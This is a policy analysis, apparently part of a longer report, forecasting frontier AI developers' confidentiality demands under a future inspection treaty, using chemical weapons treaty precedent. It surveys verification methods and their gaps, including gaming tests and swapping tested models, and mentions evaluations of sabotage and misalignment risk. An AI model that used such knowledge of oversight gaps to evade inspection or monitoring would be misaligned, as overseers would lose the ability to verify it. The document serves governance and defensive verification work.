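When CMA's board issued its policy in October 1987, negotiators in Geneva had been drafting treaty text for three years. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have no such text to respond to, and by early December 2026 no government had announced negotiations on an AI treaty with declarations or inspections. A forecast of their demands must therefore rely on how they behave under existing laws and how they treat the outside evaluators they give access to.

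### Where the international talks stand

The United States and China have come closest to negotiating. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. At a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

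An incident channel lets governments talk after something goes wrong, but it gives nobody the right to enter a data centre. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which countries began signing in September 2024, is binding, but its members report on their own measures and no inspectors visit companies.

The detailed plans for verification come from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (the individual calculations that chips perform). The proposal relies on tracking AI chips to check compliance. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. If both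 governments took that advice, they would still only be preparing for a negotiation.

### What developers say about international verification

OpenAI endorsed international inspections early. In May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most capable systems would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect them and require audits. They also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other questions to individual countries.

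*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, and each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join, and accepted that AI might one day need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials. But the essay doesn't propose international inspectors.

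In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. They were not speaking for their employers.

Developers have accepted some outside checks domestically. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

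A company's general endorsements are weak evidence of what it would do in treaty talks. CMA supported a chemical weapons ban in 1978, when no inspections were expected, and set out its conditions only once inspections became likely. Developers' responses to laws that require them to hand over particular documents are better evidence.

### What they asked for when laws required disclosure

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers a way to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google signed too, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created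 legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and their reports on risky models unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies can remove sensitive commercial information. The act itself requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

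California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

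New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It let developers redact the safety protocols they published, but the attorney general could demand a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Anthropic supported both state laws, and Amodei says it helped to pass them. In a reply to critics, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei added that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California adopted. OpenAI was more concerned about overlapping rules. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It later welcomed the signed version of the RAISE Act, although a political committee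 partly funded by OpenAI's president, Brockman, campaigned against one of the bill's sponsors.

Anthropic has also tried to replace state rules with federal ones. A draft bill it shared with Congress, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways than a rival federal bill and weaker in others, and was not convinced it was better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

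The developers disagreed about how much law they wanted, but none of the signed rules forces them to publish trade secrets. The seventh chemical demand, shielding data given to governments, is therefore one of the demands they are most likely to repeat. Developers already have this protection in California and Europe, and would give something up if they accepted a treaty without it.

### A forecast for each demand

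The table applies the associations' seven demands to AI. Every forecast is an inference from AI developers' conduct, since none has published a list of conditions for a treaty with inspections.

| No. | Chemical demand | What AI developers would be protecting | Would they repeat it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report only what verification needs, in broad ranges where possible | Compute use, data sources, training methods | Likely |
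| 2 | Agree each site's inspection terms in advance | Internal tools, research plans, unreleased models | Likely |
| 3 | Give notice of routine visits and limit their length and frequency | Unreleased models, researchers' time | Notice likely, limits uncertain |
| 4 | Keep sensitive records and samples on site | Model weights, training code, internal logs | Likely, and in a stricter form |
| 5 | Vet inspectors and bind them to secrecy | Anything an inspector could remember | Likely |
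| 6 | Punish leaks and compensate losses | Training methods, model weights | Penalties likely, compensation uncertain |
| 7 | Shield data given to governments | Risk assessments, incident reports | Likely |

The evidence has two weaknesses. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which has published more than its competitors about its dealings with evaluators, and other developers might ask for more secrecy. The companies also invited these evaluators in, and would probably be more guarded with an international inspector they had not chosen. Their present conduct is therefore better evidence of their minimum demands than of their maximum.

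### Declaring compute, data and training methods

A declaration under an AI treaty would probably begin with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Existing laws use it as a threshold. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Amodei wants mandatory testing above some level of compute. But Anthropic's example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly is "compute or training information".

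A made-up example shows what a competitor could learn from an exact figure. For a simple language model, researchers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a developer declares 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rival estimates from the model's speed and price that it has a trillion parameters (10¹²). The rival can then work out how much text the developer used:

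6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) = 10¹⁴ tokens, or 100 trillion

How to balance model size against the amount of training data is one of a developer's main technical choices. If the developer had declared only a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimate of its training data could be anywhere from about 17 trillion to 167 trillion tokens. The calculation is rougher for many current models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and do much of their learning by trial and error after the first stage of training. The concern still has the same form as the chemical companies' worry about a plant's yield.

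Developers also have evidence that competitors would study what they disclose. Ajeya Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies study one another's papers and risk reports to see how other companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, considers this a benefit because companies need such detail to copy one another's safety methods. But a training method described in enough detail to copy may also help a rival build a more capable model.

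Anthropic has already published something close to a broad range. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these estimates, but readers could not have known from it how close the figure was to two.

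Such details matter most near a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An inspector given only a range might not be able to tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold. Developers would probably still ask to report ranges, but might accept giving inspectors exact figures if other governments received only ranges.

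Developers may also want to keep their data sources confidential because a list of them can help someone sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The AI Act requires a public summary of the content used for training, and copyright was among Google's objections to the code. Sterling Chemicals had a similar worry about American regulators in 1997. Developers would therefore probably ask that nobody use their treaty declarations as evidence in unrelated cases. They might also argue that an inspector checking for dangerous capabilities doesn't need to know where the text came from.

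Developers would probably also try to limit what inspectors can investigate. Amodei wants mandatory testing and the government's power to block models to cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. OpenAI's leaders wanted their proposed agency to deal only with existential risk. CEFIC similarly asked that ad hoc inspections look only for Schedule 1 chemicals. Such a limit suits chemicals better, however, because a laboratory can test for a listed substance, while automated research is hard to examine without learning how a company does its research.

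### Agreeing the terms of access

AI companies already negotiate something like a facility agreement with each evaluator, and the terms can change quickly. Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic report, published 16 days apart, followed different rules.

The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. For the second, which METR published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that it had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted information.

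Anthropic has started to give a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six worked in the company's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools. Other developers have also given outsiders access, though perhaps less of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic. The companies are used to settling terms before they let anyone in, so they would probably ask a treaty organisation to agree terms first too.

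It is harder to predict what AI developers would try to exclude from inspections. The chemical companies wanted facility agreements to keep inspectors out of research laboratories and pilot plants, and the nearest equivalent at an AI company is a model that it uses internally but has not released. Competitors would like to know what such a model can do. It may also be the company's most capable model, so an inspector who could not examine it might miss the greatest danger.

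Developers would probably ask to keep the details of unreleased models secret, but it is uncertain whether they would try to exclude those models from outside review. Anthropic has not excluded its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model that the company considered slightly more capable overall than its best released model. Calling it "Model 2" let Anthropic discuss the risks without announcing a product. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess internal use. However, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed out that the company's newer compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

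There is less evidence about notice and time limits. Chemical plants needed notice so that staff could cover gauges and remove papers. An AI company can hide most of its files by changing an account's permissions, but it would still want time to decide which files an inspector should see, so it would probably ask for notice. Developers may care less about keeping visits short. METR's pilot study covered four weeks, and its staff at Anthropic work alongside employees, whereas the chemical treaty normally limits inspectors to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant. A company that has accepted evaluators in its offices would find it awkward to argue that it can tolerate only a few days of inspection, though it might still do so if the inspectors came from a rival country.

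### Keeping weights away from inspectors

Developers would almost certainly want their sensitive records to stay on their premises. An American chemical plant followed this principle in 1990 when it installed a locked container for inspectors, and Anthropic already applies it by having METR's team work on company equipment.

AI developers would probably also insist that model weights never reach an inspector's equipment, a demand with no close chemical precedent. A sample from a reactor might reveal a secret ingredient, but a competitor would still need a plant, raw materials and skilled staff to make the product. Someone who copies a model's weights has the product and needs only enough chips to run it. They also avoid the cost of training and can remove the developer's safeguards.

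Amodei wants the law to require strong protection for model weights, tested by regular break-in attempts and backed by government help against the most capable attackers. A company that supports such a law could hardly agree to send its weights to a laboratory in another country. Inspectors would therefore have to test the model on the developer's computers, where the developer could watch them.

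Developers could cite evaluators' own security problems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of its credit, as METR (2026) disclosed that August. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. An international organisation that held several companies' secrets would be a more attractive target, and foreign intelligence services would probably try to break in.

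Another new argument is that some information is dangerous in itself. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors. For example, test results could show which requests get past a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. SB 53 lists cybersecurity and public safety, as well as trade secrets, as reasons for redaction. The chemical associations mainly cited concerns about competitors, so their requests for secrecy were easier to recognise as commercial. An AI developer could often give both commercial and safety reasons for withholding the same document, and would very likely do so. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason had decided the matter.

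### Editing what inspectors publish

OPCW inspectors report to the inspected state and the OPCW, and the public rarely sees their findings. Chemical companies therefore had little reason to ask for the right to edit inspection reports. AI evaluators publish their reports, and Anthropic has kept some control over the text.

In 2025 Anthropic redacted evidence from a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR saw the redacted evidence and checked that the redactions were justified, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For a February 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR five passages that were left out of the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

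METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, showed how much a company might withhold after giving an evaluator more access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

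Companies do not always redact so much. METR reported that none of the four developers in the pilot study had withheld anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. That study was about the danger of AI agents operating without permission, while the November assessment was about how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which is far more valuable information to competitors. The subject of an inspection may therefore predict how much a developer will redact better than the developer's general attitude to openness does.

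Cotra explains that outsiders object to redactions because scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends on many judgements, which others can check only if they see the evidence. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge whether the evaluator is competent or too friendly with the company. Cotra accepts that companies' intellectual property makes full openness impossible. METR did not publish the prompts it used when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

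If an AI treaty required public inspection reports, developers would very likely ask to review them before publication. They would have less need to ask if the reports went only to governments, as in the chemical treaty, and would probably focus instead on which governments received a copy.

### Choosing inspectors and paying for leaks

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models and independent of the company, with no shares in it. It has chosen them itself. It works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October 2026 it was in early discussions with several other organisations. The chemical treaty lets a state reject an inspector but doesn't let the inspected company pick one, so AI developers would start from a stronger position than the chemical companies did.

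They might not insist on keeping it. Amodei would accept testing by a government agency, or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers are much more likely to demand a right to reject particular inspectors. The people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them have often worked for a developer, and may do so again. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Developers would therefore have the same reason as the chemical companies to ask for secrecy agreements that still bind inspectors after they leave the job, and perhaps for a period in which former inspectors could not join a competitor.

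The nationality of inspectors would probably cause more trouble than it did in the chemical talks. American chemical companies worried about inspectors from countries with competing firms, but they also hoped to sell to those countries. Amodei wants to keep the most advanced chips out of China. A company that holds this view would presumably object to a Chinese inspector in its offices, and Chinese developers would have similar reasons to object to an American one. Governments might object first, as they did over military sites in the 1980s.

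Developers would probably support penalties for inspectors who leak, since these would place no burden on them. It is uncertain whether they would also ask for compensation. The EU code and the two state laws set up no special scheme to compensate companies for leaks, and the companies' best-known objections were to what the rules made them disclose. This may be partly because money would not solve the problem. A government could perhaps compensate a small chemical company for a stolen process, but the weights of a leading model could be worth far more than it would agree to insure, and a payment would not stop the thief from using them. Smaller developers might care more about compensation, as small chemical companies did, because a single leak could ruin them.

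### Chemical demands that may not recur

The chemical associations came to favour wider random inspections partly because a larger pool made a visit to any one plant less likely. Frontier developers are too few to benefit in the same way. If ten companies shared 20 inspections a year, each could expect two, whether or not the treaty organisation chose them at random. Developers are therefore unlikely to ask for a wider pool to reduce their own share of visits.

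AI developers would probably also repeat the associations' other reason for wider inspections, that competitors should bear the same burden. Amodei argues that international coordination would make safety rules less burdensome for industry, because companies could comply with compatible standards. OpenAI, in its request to California, and Anthropic, in its draft bill, both sought fewer overlapping rules. In treaty talks, the companies would probably press for the same obligations on every developer above a threshold, including those in China. If the threshold stayed high, small developers would have less to fear from such a treaty than small chemical companies had from the Convention. SB 53, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

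AI developers are most likely to disagree about free trade, which the chemical producers asked for at Canberra. Anthropic wants its coalition to deny adversaries advanced chips and the machines that make them. OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, according to Mowshowitz. Companies that sell chips would have more reason than either to ask for open trade, as the makers of dual-use chemicals did, so this demand might come from the developers' suppliers.

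## Whether the chemical bargain would work for AI

The chemical associations offered their support in return for limits on what inspectors could learn. AI developers could accept a similar bargain only if inspectors could check compliance without learning what makes a company's models valuable. Researchers disagree about how far the older treaties show that this is possible.

### Two views of the precedent

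*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) makes the most direct case for copying the chemical model. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and recommends a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, "especially for industry participation". Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body 47 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for treaties between two states. These figures support an international inspectorate better than they support the chemical bargain, because they don't measure whether companies' secrets stayed safe.

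Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that states managed worse secrecy problems in nuclear arms control. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker is optimistic only about rules on training with thousands of specialised chips, and only if engineers first develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing what runs on them. Governments could meanwhile start with a limited inspection system, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones.

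*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, however, that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

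Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that AI is harder to inspect. They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. This overstates the difference, because most of the chemical treaty's industrial inspections are of plants that make, or could make, useful products. The more important difference is that a chemist can identify what is in a tank, while nobody can reliably measure everything a model could do.

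The same researchers note that the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A facility agreement with an AI developer might therefore be out of date within a year. Sweden made a similar complaint in 1991 about chemical plants, whose processes changed far more slowly than AI does.

### What an inspector could carry away

Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the whole product, which an inspector could not get from a glimpse of a chemical reactor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel either. At first sight, this is a strong reason to expect the chemical bargain to fail for AI.

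But weights are difficult to carry off unnoticed. The largest models take up terabytes, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes. A connection that carries a gigabit per second would need almost four and a half hours to send them:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds

No inspector can memorise a model's weights, and a developer can ban inspectors' devices and monitor what leaves its network. But a training method might fit into a few sentences, and an inspector who understood it would remember it after leaving. Methods therefore pose much the same problem as the know-how that Dixie Chemical wanted to protect. Limiting what inspectors see, as the chemical treaty does, is more useful for protecting methods than weights, which need strong computer security whether or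 not inspectors visit.

### When the secret is what inspectors are looking for

At most chemical plants, inspectors could check compliance without learning the plant's secrets. The West German trial inspectors, for example, could look for warfare agents and check quantities without knowing the reaction temperature. Whether AI inspectors could also check compliance without learning a developer's secrets depends on the rule they enforce.

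A limit on training compute resembles a limit on tonnes of a chemical, and inspectors could check it without learning how a company trains its models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how to enforce a different kind of limit, a halt on research that would make frontier models more capable. Inspectors would then have to find out whether a company had invented a better training method, which is what the company would most want to hide from its rivals.

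A leaked method could also help others violate the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bar member states from publishing, teaching or sharing prohibited research. Governments would then have their own reason to keep developers' methods confidential, which chemical companies could not rely on as much. But governments would also have a reason to let as few inspectors as possible see those methods.

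### A few companies, restricted in their main business

The chemical treaty has to spread a small number of inspections over thousands of plants. An AI treaty could keep inspectors permanently at each frontier developer, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Resident inspectors would understand a company's work better than visitors with 24 hours, but they would learn far more of its secrets.

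Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. If a treaty organisation published only the total compute of a country's two frontier developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A national total for hundreds of chemical plants reveals much less about any one of them.

The inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years. If an AI inspectorate did the same, many of its staff would probably then work for a company they had inspected or one of its competitors.

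A larger obstacle is that AI companies would have to give up more than chemical companies did. American chemical companies had almost no weapons business left when they endorsed the ban, so they mainly had to accept inspections of their other work. Scher assumes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models but would have to stop frontier research. Scher informally estimates that effort on such research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Better confidentiality rules would do little to compensate a company for losing that research.

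The chemical precedent might be a better guide to a narrower treaty on testing than to one that halts development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule that would require tests of whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. If the tests revealed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to address it before releasing the model widely. Developers could continue their main business under this rule, so protected access would be worth more to them than under a halt.

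Trade could be an incentive under either kind of treaty, as it was for American chemical companies. The superintelligence draft would restrict trade more than the chemical treaty does, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to any country outside the agreement. A developer might prefer inspections to losing its supply of chips.

### Governments' secrets and a draft treaty

A developer may not be free to show inspectors its own work. Under the "born secret" rule in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this rule as a precedent for restricting AI research. If the United States treated training methods the same way, a company would need the government's permission before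 a foreign inspector could read its code. American officials once put military secrecy ahead of an industry's wishes when they cut back the chemical associations' plan for random inspections.

The draft treaty tries to reconcile secrecy with close inspection. A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance and give the treaty's technical staff access to all the code and data. The draft includes several protections:

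- The developer would supervise the staff's access, with a log of what they opened.
- Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.
- After a challenge inspection, they would pass on only information relevant to the treaty.
- Facilities with national security secrets might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors.

Most of these resemble protections in the chemical treaty. *Article X*, the If Anyone Builds It website's version of part of the same draft, also requires precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets".

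Other clauses undo much of this protection. The technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training, which would take the weights out of the developer's control. It would also have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. Another article bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it does not mention code or data. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each reported run on site, so each country's officials could see code from the other's companies.

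The draft would reduce the value of what inspectors saw. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows reported runs to use only techniques on an approved list. Developers would have fewer new methods to hide because they could not legally use them in those runs. But this makes confidentiality easier by banning the work that produces the most valuable secrets, and the chemical treaty did not impose such a ban on the chemical industry.

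The draft also does less than the chemical treaty to punish leaks. It makes revealing a whistleblower's identity a violation, but its inspection articles set no penalty for leaking a company's secrets.

### Checking a rule without learning the secret

Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared computing work matches the developer's description and confirming that there is no undeclared work. Methods that protect secrets help mainly with the first task. The table compares the main options.

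| Method | What it could show | What it leaves out | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review of code, records and staff | What methods a company uses and what research it is doing | Whether the code on display is the code that ran | Inspectors could start now |
| Tests that the host runs under observation | How one model behaves on particular tests | Dangers the tests miss, and whether customers get the same model | Evaluators already do this with willing companies |
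| Secure enclaves | That a particular model got a particular test result | Whether the test measures the real danger | Nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but the hardware may not be secure enough |
| Replayed training records | That a declared run produced a declared model | Other runs on undeclared chips | Early research |
| Power meters and network taps | Whether declared work accounts for a data centre's activity | Hidden data centres | Some basic measurements available, full systems unproven |

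The choice of facts to certify is as important as the method of certifying them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that an AI treaty could certify a model's training compute, type of architecture, number of parameters, completed safety tests and limits on use. Anyone who knew both the compute and the number of parameters could estimate roughly how much data the developer had used, so a safer certificate would confirm only that the compute was below the legal limit.

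*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes on-site inspections in which officials interview a developer's staff, audit its documents and training records, and possibly review its code. Of six verification methods, Ansari rates only physical inspection as fully ready for use. But inspectors who walk through a data centre can't see what the chips are calculating. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorised training run.

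Scher suggests having an AI system review the code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't read everything. This system would resemble the "blinded" instruments proposed for chemical samples and, like them, could miss an unfamiliar method. A developer might also trick it or hide some code from it. Even an accurate report that the code contained a new training algorithm would reveal that the developer had found one.

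**Observed tests.** In the simplest version, inspectors watch the developer run their test questions on its own computers, so the model's weights never leave those computers. METR already works on Anthropic's premises, though by invitation. A hostile developer could study the questions and train its next model to pass.

The host could also test one model and sell another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often change a model after outside evaluators have tested it. Inspectors could compute a cryptographic hash of the tested model's weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the weights do. If the model that customers used later gave a different hash, the inspectors would know that the model had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

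**Secure enclaves** are protected parts of a chip that keep a computation hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer would load its weights, the inspectors would load their questions, and the chip would sign a statement of the result. Neither side would see the other's secret. But a government hosting an inspection would have physical possession of the chip and could try to break into it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack Intel's enclaves. Frontier training also uses hundreds or thousands of chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that enclaves on the H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, could not yet cover work spread over several chips.

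**Replayed training.** A developer could save copies of the weights at intervals during training and record the data used in each interval. Inspectors would later rerun some intervals and check that each one produced the next saved copy. If the records for 50 of 1,000 intervals were false and inspectors reran 50 intervals at random, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one with false records.

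Rerunning even 5 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's limit for new training. The computers used for the rerun would also handle the developer's weights and data, so both sides would have to trust them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would avoid this problem, but they are too slow for frontier training.

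At the Akzo plant in 1989, inspectors compared raw materials with shipments to see whether anything was missing. Baker and colleagues describe a similar check for data centres. Inspectors would estimate a site's total computing from its electricity use, then see whether the declared jobs added up to that amount. But Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power readings would mistake other computing for AI training.

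A network tap would record data moving between chips or in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures a cluster's traffic so that inspectors can check it later, but the device is only a schematic design so far. The recordings would contain sensitive data, so inspectors would need a secure way to analyse them.

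Chips with built-in meters would take longer still. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, or five and a half to eight years in total. A treaty signed before then would have to rely heavily on inspectors, interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. These methods need the least new technology, but they also expose the most confidential information to people who could remember it. The superintelligence draft would even cancel non-disclosure agreements that prevented employees from reporting violations.

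None of the privacy-preserving methods would find a secret laboratory. Scher cites research which found that developers needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors could not reliably find so little equipment, so a research ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, even if every known developer cooperated.

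### Which developers could afford the bargain

Large chemical companies could accept inspections partly because the cost was small compared with their sales. The largest AI developers would have the same advantage. They could hire compliance staff and set aside computers for inspectors, while a small company would have to take people and computers away from its main work.

The size of the difference would depend on where negotiators set the thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a small company might need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a week's training. California's threshold for frontier models is 10,000 times that amount, which exempts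 most small developers.

The draft would also protect established companies from new competitors. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep running them, but a newcomer could not legally train another on the same scale. Unlike large chemical companies, though, the established AI companies would have to give up a lot for this advantage, because they could not train larger models either and could make only limited changes to the ones they had.

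A treaty that required only testing and inspection would be easier for large developers to accept, and they might want it to cover smaller rivals too. Ansari relays warnings that established AI companies could capture a system for controlling compute, but gives no example of one doing so. The chemical case lends the concern some support, since large producers favoured wider inspections partly to spread the burden. Governments could help small developers by paying for inspections and setting high thresholds. But high thresholds would leave more room for dangerous work below them, especially as better methods reduce the compute needed to train a capable model.
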